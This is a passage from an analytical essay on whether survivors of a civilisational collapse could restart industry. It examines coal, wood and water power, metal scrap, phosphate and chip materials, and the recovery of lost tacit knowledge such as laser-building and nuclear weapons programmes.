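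Reserves are only the coal that miners could extract with current technology, and the total amount in the ground is much larger. In 1975 the US Geological Survey estimated that the United States alone had 4 trillion short tons, about 16 times what the EIA now counts as recoverable there. A newer survey, which covers only federally managed land, found 356 billion short tons outside Alaska and 4.2 billion short tons of reserves at active mines, according to the broadcaster WDRB.

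People without heavy machinery would care most about coal near the surface. EIA's *Annual Coal Report 2024* estimates that the United States had about 131 billion tonnes of it at the start of 2025, of which miners could recover about 95 billion. Operating surface mines held less than 5 billion tonnes of that.

For a sense of scale, Britain was the world's leading industrial country in 1854, and NBER's *Coal Production for United Kingdom* puts its output that year at 64.7 million long tons, or about 66 million tonnes. (NBER is the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization.)

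| Stock of coal | Billion tonnes | Years it would last at Britain's 1854 output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World reserves | 1,074 | 16,000 |
| US recoverable reserves, all depths | 226 | 3,400 |
| US recoverable reserves, surface-minable | 95 | 1,400 |
| US surface mines now operating | 4.8 | 73 |

These comparisons are by weight, and some American coal gives much less heat than British coal did. EIA also counts coal as minable if modern methods can extract it, whether or not mining it would be profitable.

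Oil and gas look less promising. BP's statistical review for 2021 put proved reserves at about 1.7 trillion barrels of oil and 188 trillion cubic metres of gas. But Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that survivors would struggle to get much oil, because people have already extracted most of what was easy to reach. They might find some in the storage tanks of old refineries, if it hadn't leaked away or burned. Gas usually requires deep wells and sealed pipes, so survivors would rely mostly on coal for fossil fuel during the first few generations.

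### One large mine

Rodriguez argues that survivors would have enough fuel, using the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, the largest coal mine in the world when she wrote. She says it produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850, and that people could reach the coal without particularly advanced technology because it is a surface mine.

Her figure for the mine is about right. EIA's *Annual Coal Report 2017* gives 101.6 million short tons for the year before, or 92 million tonnes. Her comparison with Britain looks too generous. British output was already 66 million tonnes in 1854, when the NBER series starts, and the mine produced about 1.4 times that. For the mine to have produced twice Britain's 1850 output, British output would have had to grow by more than 40% between 1850 and 1854, and it barely changed between 1854 and 1858.

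The mine's coal is also poorer, holding about 8,800 British thermal units of heat a pound according to Mining Weekly's *North Antelope Rochelle mine, US*. If British coal averaged 12,500, a typical value for good bituminous coal, the mine's 2017 output held about as much heat as Britain's in 1854. That still supports Rodriguez's main point, since a single mine matched the coal supply of the most industrialized country of its day.

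Production has fallen since then. EIA's *Annual Coal Report 2023* gives 62 million short tons. The mine's owner, Peabody, reports 65 million in 2025 and reserves of 1.23 billion on its page *North Antelope Rochelle Mine*. At the 2025 rate, those reserves would last about 19 years, though there would still be coal around the mine.

### Digging without diesel

The mine depends on very large machines. Peabody's crews remove the rock above the seam with explosives, bulldozers, trucks, power shovels and draglines, which are huge excavators that drag a bucket across the ground on cables (Lohkamp and Kyle, 2022, *Technical Report Summary North Antelope Rochelle Mine*). World Coal's *World's largest mine ships its 2 billionth short ton of coal* reports that the first 2 billion short tons took 83 million hours of work. That is about 22 tonnes of coal per hour of work.

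How far people with picks and barrows would fall short depends on the coal's depth and thickness. Mining Weekly reports that the seam is 9 to 24 metres thick and lies 15 to 107 metres below the surface. If a worker can clear five cubic metres of rock a day and a cubic metre of coal weighs 1.3 tonnes, a day's clearing exposes about ten tonnes of coal where 15 metres of rock cover 24 metres of coal, but only about half a tonne where 107 metres of rock cover 9 metres of coal.

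The good site would need about 320 workers to expose a million tonnes of coal a year, and the bad one about 6,000, if each worked 300 days. More people would have to dig the coal and carry it out, and the deep pit would need more workers than this estimate because every barrowload would have a long climb. But a million tonnes is a lot of coal for a society starting again. It would supply nearly 90,000 horsepower day and night in engines as efficient as the later ones Allen describes, even allowing for its low heat content.

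Energy return on investment is the energy a fuel supplies divided by the energy people spend to get it. A labourer might eat 15 megajoules of food a day. Even at the bad site, a labourer's daily clearing would expose half a tonne of this coal, which holds about 10,000 megajoules, almost 700 times the energy in the food. The full return would be much lower, since it would have to include the energy used for tools, explosives, haulage and growing the food, but the coal would probably still supply many times the energy spent to get it. Feeding several thousand people who weren't farming would be a harder problem.

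Survivors could look for where the seam is closest to the surface. It slopes by less than three degrees, so on level ground it gets at most about five metres deeper for every hundred metres a pit advances. Lohkamp and Kyle report that many coal beds in the area have burned or weathered where they reached the surface, so some of the easiest coal is gone. Old pits might help, because the miners would have left some coal uncovered, at least until water or loose rock buried it again.

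Water is a problem in the working pits too, and Peabody pumps groundwater out of part of the mine to keep the ground stable. Survivors could start with pumps driven by horses or windmills and dig deeper once they had steam engines. Anyone who reopened a flooded coal pit would have a reason to build an early, inefficient engine and the fuel to run it. This answers Dartnell's worry about how steam power could start.

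Transport might limit survivors more than digging. Wyoming is far from the sea and from most cities, and the mine sends its coal out by rail. World Coal's *EIA* (2019) reports that transport, mostly by train, made up nearly two-thirds of the delivered cost of Powder River Basin coal at power stations in 2018. Carts would cost far more, so survivors would have to build their workshops beside the coal or dig somewhere with better transport. Illinois has about 9 billion tonnes of recoverable surface coal and borders both the Mississippi and the Ohio, though its seams are much thinner than Wyoming's.

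Two of the premises behind "industry can be built only once" are false for a collapse in the near future. People haven't used up all the easy coal deposits, and in some places survivors could reach some of the remaining coal with simple tools instead of modern industry. A society in a region without coal would need to trade for it or find another fuel.

### Whether industry needed coal the first time

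How much this matters depends on how much coal contributed to the first industrial revolution, and economic historians' estimates of that differ widely.

Gregory Clark and David Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007), compiled coal prices at the mine and in the market, firewood prices, and the rents that mine operators paid landowners for the right to dig. If coal in the ground had been extremely valuable, landowners could have charged high rents. Clark and Jacks concluded from the rents that coal reserves added a negligible amount to English incomes during the industrial revolution. They also found that coal output grew mainly because demand rose, not because mining technology improved, and that the same growth could have happened before 1760.

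In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2021), Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke compared the populations of European cities near coalfields with those of cities farther away, before and after coal-using machines became available. Since people may have opened mines near cities that were already growing, Fernihough and O'Rourke also measured each city's distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, when much of Europe's coal formed, because cities could not have affected where those rocks were. They found that being near coal had a strong effect on city size from 1800 onward. By their estimate, coal explains at least 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900, and the effect remains when they leave out the United Kingdom.

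Both results could be correct, because the studies measure different things. Rents can be low because coal is useless or because it is so plentiful that landowners have to compete, and in England it was plentiful. Rents also leave out what people learned by using coal, such as how to build a better engine. The city study instead overstates how much coal added to Europe as a whole, because some of the people who moved to towns near coalfields would have lived in other towns if there had been no coal.

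Neither study shows what would have happened in a world with no coal at all. Judging by the rents, one country could have done without its own reserves fairly cheaply, perhaps by importing coal or burning something else. Industry also seems to go where the coal is when people have a choice, judging by the cities. Rebuilders without coal would not have that choice, and their industry would probably be smaller and slower, but neither result implies that they would have none.

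### Charcoal and other uses of wood

Charcoal is the most obvious replacement for coal in making iron. Rodriguez notes that it burns hotter than coal and produces fewer pollutants, and that coal displaced it because coal was easier to get than timber. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that he thought a large fraction of Brazil's steel was still made with charcoal from sustainably managed forests. Charcoal can therefore work in a modern iron industry, though Brazil's producers have roads, machinery and customers that survivors would lack.

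Wrigley estimated that woods covering half of Britain's 23 million hectares could fuel the production of at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year, or about one tonne for every nine hectares. At that rate, an ironworks making 10,000 tonnes a year would need about 92,000 hectares of woodland, equal to a square about 30 kilometres on each side.

Better forestry and furnaces would greatly reduce the land needed. Suppose a hectare grows ten tonnes of dry wood a year, four tonnes of wood make a tonne of charcoal, and a furnace burns one tonne of charcoal for each tonne of crude iron. These are favourable assumptions, not measurements. The same 10,000 tonnes of iron would then need only 4,000 hectares, a square just over six kilometres on each side. Turning the crude iron into steel or wrought iron would take more fuel.

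Even on Wrigley's figure, making a million tonnes of iron a year would take about 9 million hectares of forest, an area the size of Portugal, out of roughly 4 billion hectares worldwide. There would be enough wood for a good deal of iron, provided the trees grew close enough to the furnaces to keep the charcoal affordable to transport.

Land for growing wood would be easiest to find soon after the collapse. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. As the population recovered, people would want the land for food again, and wood would become expensive, as it did in Elizabethan England. Charcoal therefore suits early recovery better than late recovery. Long Now describes Dartnell's combination of wood and renewable electricity as workable only if the population stays small enough. That could still mean many millions of people, and they would have time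 to look for something better.

Wood could also replace some of what people now get from oil. During the world wars, many Europeans ran vehicles on wood gas made in an onboard burner. Survivors could make ethanol or methanol for engines, but Rodriguez warns that keeping even one car running would take an immense amount of land. Wood might be more useful as a source of chemicals. If people heat it in a sealed metal container and cool the vapours, they get acetic acid, acetone, methanol and tar, and they can separate the tar into turpentine, creosote and pitch. These would help them make solvents, explosives and waterproofing, although in much smaller quantities than the modern oil industry produces.

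### Power from wind, water and sunlight

Near a river, water power is a better way to run machines than burning wood. Dartnell's windmills and waterwheels could be similar to medieval ones. A generator needs little more than magnets, copper wire, and the knowledge that moving a magnet past a wire produces a current. Survivors could also use salvaged car alternators.

Rodriguez describes a test in which researchers fitted a traditional windmill with a generator and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. By her figures, the average European uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year across all forms of energy, and the average American uses 90,000. One windmill would therefore supply slightly more energy than one European uses. That wouldn't sustain a modern way of life for everybody, but it could run lathes, pumps, lights and a radio in a village with no other power.

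Solar panels would probably come much later. Dartnell points out that they need extremely pure silicon, made with much the same technology as computer chips, so a society would need plenty of energy and an advanced industry before it could make them. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight to boil water for a steam turbine are much simpler.

Producing heat without fuel is harder than producing motion. In principle, a dam or a wind farm could power an electric furnace, but making the first turbines and cables takes metal from a fuel-burning furnace. Charcoal or a small coal mine could supply that fuel. Electricity from rivers could then provide more of the heat, and the society's total need for fuel would grow more slowly than its output.

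### Electricity for AI

Advanced AI would need energy at a later stage of rebuilding, in the form of electricity for data centres. That electricity could come from hydropower instead of coal. A shortage of coal could stop a society from developing chips, but it wouldn't by itself keep a society that already had them from running them.

Suppose that training and running advanced AI took a steady supply of one gigawatt. Over a year this comes to 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, or the output of about 175,000 of the windmills that Rodriguez describes. Powering a data centre with that many windmills would be impractical, but a single large dam could be enough. The turbines at the Three Gorges Dam in China can produce 22.5 gigawatts at full power, and the much older Hoover Dam can produce about two, so either could supply a gigawatt when it had enough water. A society that had rebuilt large dams could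 choose to use a good share of their output for AI.

Building a new dam takes a lot of cement, which takes a lot of heat to make. Survivors might be able to repair an old dam instead. Rodriguez expects reinforced concrete to last for several hundred years, so some dams might still be standing when people could again make turbines for them, although floods or silt would have ruined others.

A small population might also find it hard to justify building the dam, the chip factories and the data centre, which would compete with farms and hospitals for workers. Growth in population and wealth could solve that problem, which doesn't depend on how much fuel is left in the ground.

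### The date of the collapse

Almost all the figures so far describe a collapse in the next few decades. A later collapse could leave survivors with less fuel. The International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2025* reports that world coal consumption and production were at record levels. If Americans kept mining at their 2022 rate and took only surface coal, the recoverable surface coal would last about 175 years. Miners would probably take the shallowest seams first, so digging by hand would become harder long before that coal ran out.

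Dartnell's doubts about rebuilding without fossil fuels assume a world without accessible coal. He told 80,000 Hours that he had imagined such a world for his essay, where the collapse might come 100 or 200 years from now or the survivors might live too far from a surface mine. For a collapse today, he thinks people would only need to dig open pits to get coal.

The amount left in 2150 or 2200 depends mainly on how soon the world stops burning coal. If clean energy replaces it within a few decades, even a collapse centuries later would leave survivors with large deposits. If not, they might have to rely on charcoal and water power from the beginning, as in the wood-based recovery described above, which looks slower and less certain but not hopeless.

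### Buying coal mines for survivors

As a more direct way to leave coal for survivors, MacAskill proposed at an Effective Altruism Global conference that philanthropists buy a coal mine and keep the coal in the ground. This would also reduce carbon emissions. In *Should we buy coal mines?*, Halstead (2022) spent about 50 hours investigating the idea, spoke to more than ten experts, and concluded that most donors could do more good in other ways.

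The price of a mine is only a small part of the cost. The economist Alex Tabarrok pointed to a mine on sale for $7.8 million, but Halstead estimates that a buyer would need more than $100 million to restore the land and compensate the owner of the coal for lost payments. He estimates that a 20-year lease on North Antelope Rochelle would cost more than $6 billion.

The law is another obstacle. Between 33% and 40% of American coal lies on land managed by the federal Bureau of Land Management, where anyone who leases a deposit must mine it or lose the lease. Australia has no rule this strict, but its states decide who gets a lease, and Halstead doubts that any would knowingly give one to an environmentalist. He also thinks much American coal will stay underground anyway because demand has been falling, so a buyer could spend a fortune protecting coal that no one would have mined.

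One commenter, who claims to know the industry, replied that Halstead should have priced deposits that are too expensive to mine today. These cost far less to buy, perhaps $10 million to $100 million for a billion tonnes, and often need no restoration because nobody has mined them. Halstead answered that these deposits are the most likely to be left alone even if nobody buys them. They may also be less useful to survivors, since coal that a modern company can't mine at a profit is often in deep, thin or remote seams.

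Another commenter estimated how much the purchases would reduce the risk that humanity never recovers. They assumed a 2% chance of collapse over the relevant period and a 5% chance that industry would then fail to return, for a combined risk of one in a thousand. They guessed that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would remove only a twentieth of this risk. On those numbers, keeping an extra 1% of the world's coal underground would cost about $500 billion and reduce the risk by five in a million. Clean energy research would be about 20 times as cost-effective, even without careful targeting, because it would also leave more fuel unburned. All these inputs are guesses, but the gap is wide enough that research would still come out ahead if they were fairly far off.

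*The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* (2022) suggests stockpiling mined coal. At 2020 mine prices, the government could have bought the country's entire output for that year, about 490 million tonnes, for about $17 billion, not counting transport and storage. That is more than seven times Britain's output in 1854. Survivors could use the coal without first rebuilding a mining industry, and coal miners would have a reason to support the plan.

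Commenters objected that large piles of coal can catch fire, and that a government buying so much would push up the price, which would encourage companies to dig more. Some of the extra coal would come from the same surface deposits that survivors might need.

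## Whether enough metal and phosphate is left

Metal remains after it is used, so nobody would need to stockpile it for survivors the way some people propose stockpiling coal. Mining moves metal from ore deposits to cities, and manufacturing mixes it with other materials. Survivors could look for it in ruins as well as in the ground. Phosphate fertilizer is more like coal, because much of it washes away after farmers spread it.

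### Falling ore grades

Ore grade is the percentage of metal in the rock that a mine sends to its mill. According to 911Metallurgist's *Copper Resources and Technology* (2016), the continental crust contains about 0.0058% copper on average, while commercial copper ore contains 0.5% to 6%. The average grade of copper ore in the United States was more than 3% around 1900 and later fell to about 0.5%. The mining consultancy AME puts the world average at 0.75% in 2005 and 0.56% in 2023.

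Even if the mill loses none of the metal, a tonne of copper takes about 33 tonnes of ore at a grade of 3% and about 180 tonnes at 0.56%. Rötzer and Schmidt (2020) note in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production* that an open-pit mine may also have to remove ten tonnes or more of waste rock for each tonne of ore. For the most common type of ore, the mill then grinds the rock to a powder and uses chemicals and froth to collect the copper minerals, producing a concentrate of about 30% copper for the smelter.

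Lower grades don't mean that copper is about to run out. Rötzer and Schmidt attribute the fall partly to rising demand and to new methods that made poorer deposits usable. They find that better technology has so far offset the extra energy that poorer ore requires. *Copper* (Flanagan 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, puts reserves at 980 million tonnes, about 43 years of mining at the 2025 rate. But identified deposits hold about 1.5 billion tonnes, and USGS estimates that undiscovered ones hold another 3.5 billion. Some of the remaining ore is rich. S&P Global reports that grades stopped falling in 2022 because companies had opened some high-grade deposits.

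Survivors couldn't count on having the large trucks, explosives and powered grinding mills that make poor ore worth mining. Without them, rock with half a percent of copper would be almost useless. Even modern companies can't extract some copper economically. *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed?* (2023) describes a "mineralogical barrier", a grade below which copper atoms are locked inside ordinary silicate rock instead of forming separate sulphide minerals. If people had to start again from ore alone, Hoyle's argument would be fairly strong for copper.

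### Metal in buildings, vehicles and cables

People starting again after a collapse would also have the copper that earlier miners dug up. The International Resource Panel's *Metal Stocks in Society*, a review of 54 studies for the United Nations Environment Programme, found reasonably detailed estimates of the amount in use for only five metals: aluminium, copper, iron, lead and zinc. An encyclopedia entry on the review, *Metal Stocks in Society report*, gives world averages of about 50 kilograms of copper and more than two tonnes of iron per person.

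Rich countries have much more metal in use per person. UNEP (2010) reports that copper in use in the United States rose from 73 kilograms per person in 1932 to 238 in 1999. *Steel all over the world* estimates that OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, have between 6 and 16 tonnes of iron in use per person.

If a catastrophe killed people but left their buildings and machines, fewer survivors would mean more metal for each. For 8 billion people, the world averages per person imply at least 400 million tonnes of copper and 16 billion tonnes of iron in use. The true totals are probably higher, since the copper average dates from 2000 and Asia has built a great deal since then.

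| Share of people who survive | Copper per survivor | Iron per survivor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 kg | 4 tonnes |
| 10% | 500 kg | 20 tonnes |
| 1% | 5 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

If 1% of people survived, each would inherit nearly 70 times as much copper as an American had in 1932, when the United States was already industrialized. The world's refineries now produce about 3.6 kilograms of copper per person a year. If each of the 80 million survivors used that much, the inherited copper would last about 1,400 years, even without recycling.

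An early industrial society would use less copper than people do today. If each survivor used one kilogram of copper and 100 kilograms of iron a year, the copper would last 5,000 years and the iron 2,000. That iron figure is close to Britain's output per person around 1850. If the population grew by 1% a year, the copper would last about 400 years and the iron about 300. With the same growth but only a tenth of the iron within reach, the iron would last about 110 years, which is still longer than the time from Newcomen's engine to the first steam railways.

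How much of this metal survivors could use depends on where they lived and what caused the collapse. A pandemic would leave cities standing, while a nuclear war could burn or contaminate the places with the most metal. Survivors in a poor farming region would inherit far less metal than average and might have to bring it from distant cities. But even a few abandoned towns could supply a small workshop for generations.

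### Rust, alloys and recycling

Survivors' descendants might not need the metal for centuries, and by then some of it would have corroded. Rodriguez guesses that some iron and steel objects would last for thousands of years, though modern skyscrapers would stand for less than a century. Thin sheets, such as car bodies, would rust through much sooner than thick beams.

Rust can be smelted like the main iron ores, because it is also iron combined with oxygen. Pure iron oxide is about 70% iron by weight. This is why Dartnell thinks corroded ruins would make good ore, but smelting it would take fuel. On the favourable charcoal assumptions used earlier, smelting 100 kilograms of iron a year for each of 80 million people would take about 3 million hectares of managed woodland, roughly the area of Belgium. Survivors would save a lot of fuel by using steel before it rusted.

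The heat needed would depend on the metal. A smith can reshape sound steel by heating and hammering it, without melting it. Melting it takes about 1,500°C, which requires a much better furnace. Aluminium melts at 660°C, so people could cast it over a charcoal fire. Charcoal can also turn rust back into iron, but it can't turn corroded aluminium back into metal in any practical furnace. Making aluminium from its ore takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a tonne, so one of the windmills that Rodriguez describes could power only about three and a half tonnes of production a year. Survivors with little electricity would have to keep their scrap aluminium from corroding.

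Copper resists corrosion, and most of it is easy to reuse. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) reports that people use about two-thirds of it in pure form, mainly in wires, cables and plumbing. Another 20% goes into brass, mixed with zinc, and about 5% into bronze, mixed with tin. Survivors could melt and recast both alloys without separating the metals. Steel scrap is harder to reuse, because any copper wiring that gets into the furnace is very hard to remove and can make the steel crack when it is shaped hot.

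Philibert and Arndt report that copper performs just as well after repeated recycling, but that people don't collect all of it. UNEP estimates that copper stays in a building for 25 to 40 years. If people replaced their copper goods every 30 years and lost 10% of the metal each time, 35% would remain in use after 300 years and about 0.5% after 1,500. If they lost 30% each time, less than 3% would remain in use after 300 years. Later generations could dig up some of the lost copper from rubbish dumps, but the rest would be too thinly scattered to collect.

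Scrap could therefore support an industrial society for a few centuries, but probably not for thousands of years unless people wasted very little. During those centuries they could use scrap to build the pumps, drills and mills needed to mine poorer ore. They could also replace some copper with aluminium. Philibert and Arndt note that aluminium conducts only 61% as well as copper of the same thickness but weighs a third as much, and that power companies already use it for overhead lines.

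A shortage of metal looks less likely to block recovery permanently than a shortage of any other material in Hoyle's argument. A long recovery wouldn't use up the scrap by itself, because recycling losses occur only when people reuse the metal. Later collapses would be harder to recover from, because each industrial society would scatter more metal and leave less high-grade ore.

### Phosphate

Crops need phosphorus, and nothing can replace it. Farmers get most of their phosphorus fertilizer from phosphate rock. Rodriguez considers phosphorus the hardest of the three main plant nutrients to obtain, partly because so much of it runs off the fields. The other two are potassium, which people can get from wood ash, and nitrogen, which they can get from manure.

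*Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski, 2026) puts world reserves at 73 billion tonnes and 2025 production at 250 million tonnes. The reserves would last about 290 years at that rate. Total resources, which include rock that isn't worth mining today, exceed 300 billion tonnes and would last at least 1,200 years. A population of 80 million using as much per person as today would need 2.5 million tonnes a year, so the reserves alone would last about 29,000 years. Phosphate could run short only after the population had largely recovered.

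Rodriguez expects that phosphorus won't seriously limit farming for several centuries. The opposing view is that reserves would probably run out around the second or third rebuilding. Both claims could be true, because two or three rebuildings could easily include several centuries of farming at today's scale. If the present civilization uses phosphate at the current rate for another century and then collapses, and two rebuilt civilizations each do the same, together they would use 75 billion tonnes, slightly more than today's reserves. The rest of the known resources, if they could be mined, would last about nine more centuries at that rate.

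The location of the phosphate might matter sooner than the total amount. Morocco has 50 of the 73 billion tonnes, so most of the world would depend on long-distance shipping. China, Egypt, Tunisia, Russia and Algeria each have more than two billion tonnes. The United States has about one billion, enough for 50 years at its current output, and Jasinski reports that producers in Florida already have shrinking reserves and poorer rock.

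Farmers could make phosphate rock last longer by returning manure and human waste to the fields. Rodriguez also suggests using crushed animal bones on small farms. Sulphuric acid would make the phosphorus in bones easier for plants to absorb, but people have already mined most of the sulphur in easily reached volcanic deposits. She thinks survivors who knew enough chemistry could instead get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral.

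A society without phosphate rock could still farm, as people did for thousands of years before they mined it, but its harvests would be smaller, so fewer people could work outside farming. That might keep a civilization too small to support an advanced chip industry, even if it could easily make steel and steam engines. This shortage would be a serious problem after several rebuildings, but much less so after a collapse in the near future.

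### Materials for chips

A civilization with plenty of iron and copper would still need other materials to make chips. Silicon, the main one, comes from silica, the chief ingredient of quartz and most sand. USGS's *Silicon* (2026) describes the world's resources as abundant.

Manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles. This quartz is harder to find because it must be very pure, or it can contaminate the silicon. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, defines high-purity quartz as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Only a few places are known to have much of it. Quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, can be more than 99.999% pure. In 2025 China announced reserves of over 35 million tonnes, but in initial tests that quartz was only 99.995% to 99.998% pure.

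If natural high-purity quartz ran out, people could grow quartz crystals in a factory. The raw quartz for growing them is plentiful, so a society that had learned the process could replace Spruce Pine's quartz. The grown crystals cost about $200 a kilogram, while natural high-purity quartz costs between 50 cents and $12.

Gallium and germanium, which go into some specialized chips, are by-products of other industries. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that the world's bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, over 1,000 times the amount produced in 2025. But a tonne of bauxite holds only about 50 grams, so producers extract gallium while processing the ore for aluminium. A society that got all its aluminium from scrap could not get gallium this way. Germanium comes from zinc ores and some lignite, a soft brown coal. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*,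 reports that nobody has reliable figures for its reserves, but that silicon or a gallium compound can replace it in certain electronics.

Neon, krypton and xenon come from air, so people can't exhaust them. Chipmakers use neon in the lasers that print many circuit patterns. According to *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, producing one cubic metre of xenon takes more than 10 million cubic metres of air. Producers liquefy the air and then separate the gases, but only plants that make over 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a day can do this profitably. Most of these plants supply steelworks, so a society with a small steel industry might find neon very expensive.

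Helium is the one gas that could become truly scarce, because it comes mainly from natural gas fields and escapes into the atmosphere once released. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, gives known resources of about 40 billion cubic metres, enough for about 210 years at the 2025 rate. Plants that extract neon from air also capture some helium, but far less than gas fields supply. If helium ran short, chipmakers would have to recycle it carefully or redesign the processes that depend on it.

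For most of these materials, the obstacle would be separating and purifying them, not a lack of atoms. To do that, rebuilders would need large metal and chemical industries and people who knew how to run them.

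## Whether lost know-how could be recovered

Running a smelter or a chemical works takes skills that nobody has fully written down, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. People learn them by practice or from someone who already has them. If everyone with these skills died without training anyone, rebuilders would have to work them out again, even if they had all the books.

### A laser that nobody could build from papers

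In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later visited five in North America.

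Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. A web page about his work, *Collins*, quotes his 1985 book as saying that nobody succeeded by learning from a "middle man", someone who had not built the laser himself.

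In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that one reason for the failures was a long wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode. The wire's inductance, which slows changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long wire up to the electrode, while those who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

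Even the experts didn't know which details mattered. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. One British laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

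Some of the missing information could have been written down. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something, but never enough for others to do it. People writing a manual for survivors would have no reason to hold anything back, and they could give the advice to keep the wire short in one sentence. Collins also accepted that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading about it. A British and a French laboratory each built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians did.

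Rediscovery can take much longer than that. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing. Western scientists couldn't reproduce them for about twenty years, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

### Building the bomb again

Nuclear weapons are a much larger test case. In 1995, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of whether such weapons could be "uninvented", which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that if bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge, that knowledge could disappear after a long break, perhaps two generations. Even people who still had the drawings would then have to reinvent the bomb. They tested this by studying the history of bomb programmes and interviewing nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

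The first atomic bomb programme was much harder than its physicists expected. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems.

Later programmes had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, so one might expect them to have been faster. The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled show the opposite for the atomic bomb:

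| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff the design centre but needed many times that number. He later said his scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

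Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory. In 1944 British planners expected reactors and weapons together to need a staff of under 400, but by 1952 there were more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The explosive charges shrank unevenly as they set, and the team had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested bomb design from China and still took several years to master the explosive system that compresses the core.

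These delays had causes other than the difficulty of recovering skills. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and most had far less money than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They also point out that every country's first test seems to have worked, which is evidence against the idea that the skill can pass only from person to person.

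Knowing that a bomb was possible did help. Governments became willing to pay for one, and the Soviet team could concentrate on plutonium first instead of pursuing every option at once. Three of the four countries that later built a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, needed less time than the United States had. The weapons designers also seemed more confident that written knowledge was enough to build a hydrogen bomb than an atomic bomb.

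MacKenzie and Spinardi expected that anyone reinventing the bomb could also borrow skills from related industries, such as nuclear power and shaping explosive blasts for mining. Rebuilders couldn't rely on this, because a collapse would destroy those industries too. All the countries in the table already had power stations, universities and engineering firms, so their three to ten years is the time they took to add one difficult technology to a working economy.

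### Skills that societies have lost

Rodriguez mentions two cases in which people lost a skill even though they had examples to copy. One is Roman concrete. Rodriguez writes that people mostly lost the ability to build with concrete until 1824, when Joseph Aspdin patented Portland cement. That was more than 1,300 years after the western Roman Empire fell, and Roman concrete buildings stood the whole time.

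She thinks modern society is safer because it has books, but the Romans had books too. The architect Vitruvius described how to mix lime with volcanic ash, and copies of his work survived the Middle Ages. People who needed concrete brought it back by experimenting. In the 1750s John Smeaton had to build a lighthouse on a rock that the sea covered at high tide, so he tested different kinds of lime until he found one that would set under water. Portland cement, which came later, was a new material, but it did the same job as the Roman one.

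The other case is canoe-building on the Torres Islands in the Pacific. The islanders went for generations without the ability to build seaworthy canoes, so they could not travel far. They still lacked the skill when the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described the loss in 1912. He thought the specialist builders had died out. People elsewhere in the region still built canoes and could have taught the islanders, who had no easy way to reach them without canoes.

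More recently, one of the world's best-funded industries lost the know-how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States stopped making it in 1989 and needed more about ten years later, when it began refurbishing the warheads. By then the factory had closed, and most of its staff had left and had kept few records. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the product didn't work properly. They eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity that had been in one of the original ingredients, and that modern purification removed it. The original makers hadn't known that the impurity mattered. Production resumed in about 2008, nearly twenty years after it stopped.

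Know-how can be recovered even after a very long gap. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite archaeologists who taught themselves to make Paleolithic-style stone tools, using methods that had long since disappeared from industrial societies. Nobody can be sure that the archaeologists strike the stone as the original toolmakers did, but this wouldn't matter to rebuilders as long as the tools were sharp.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

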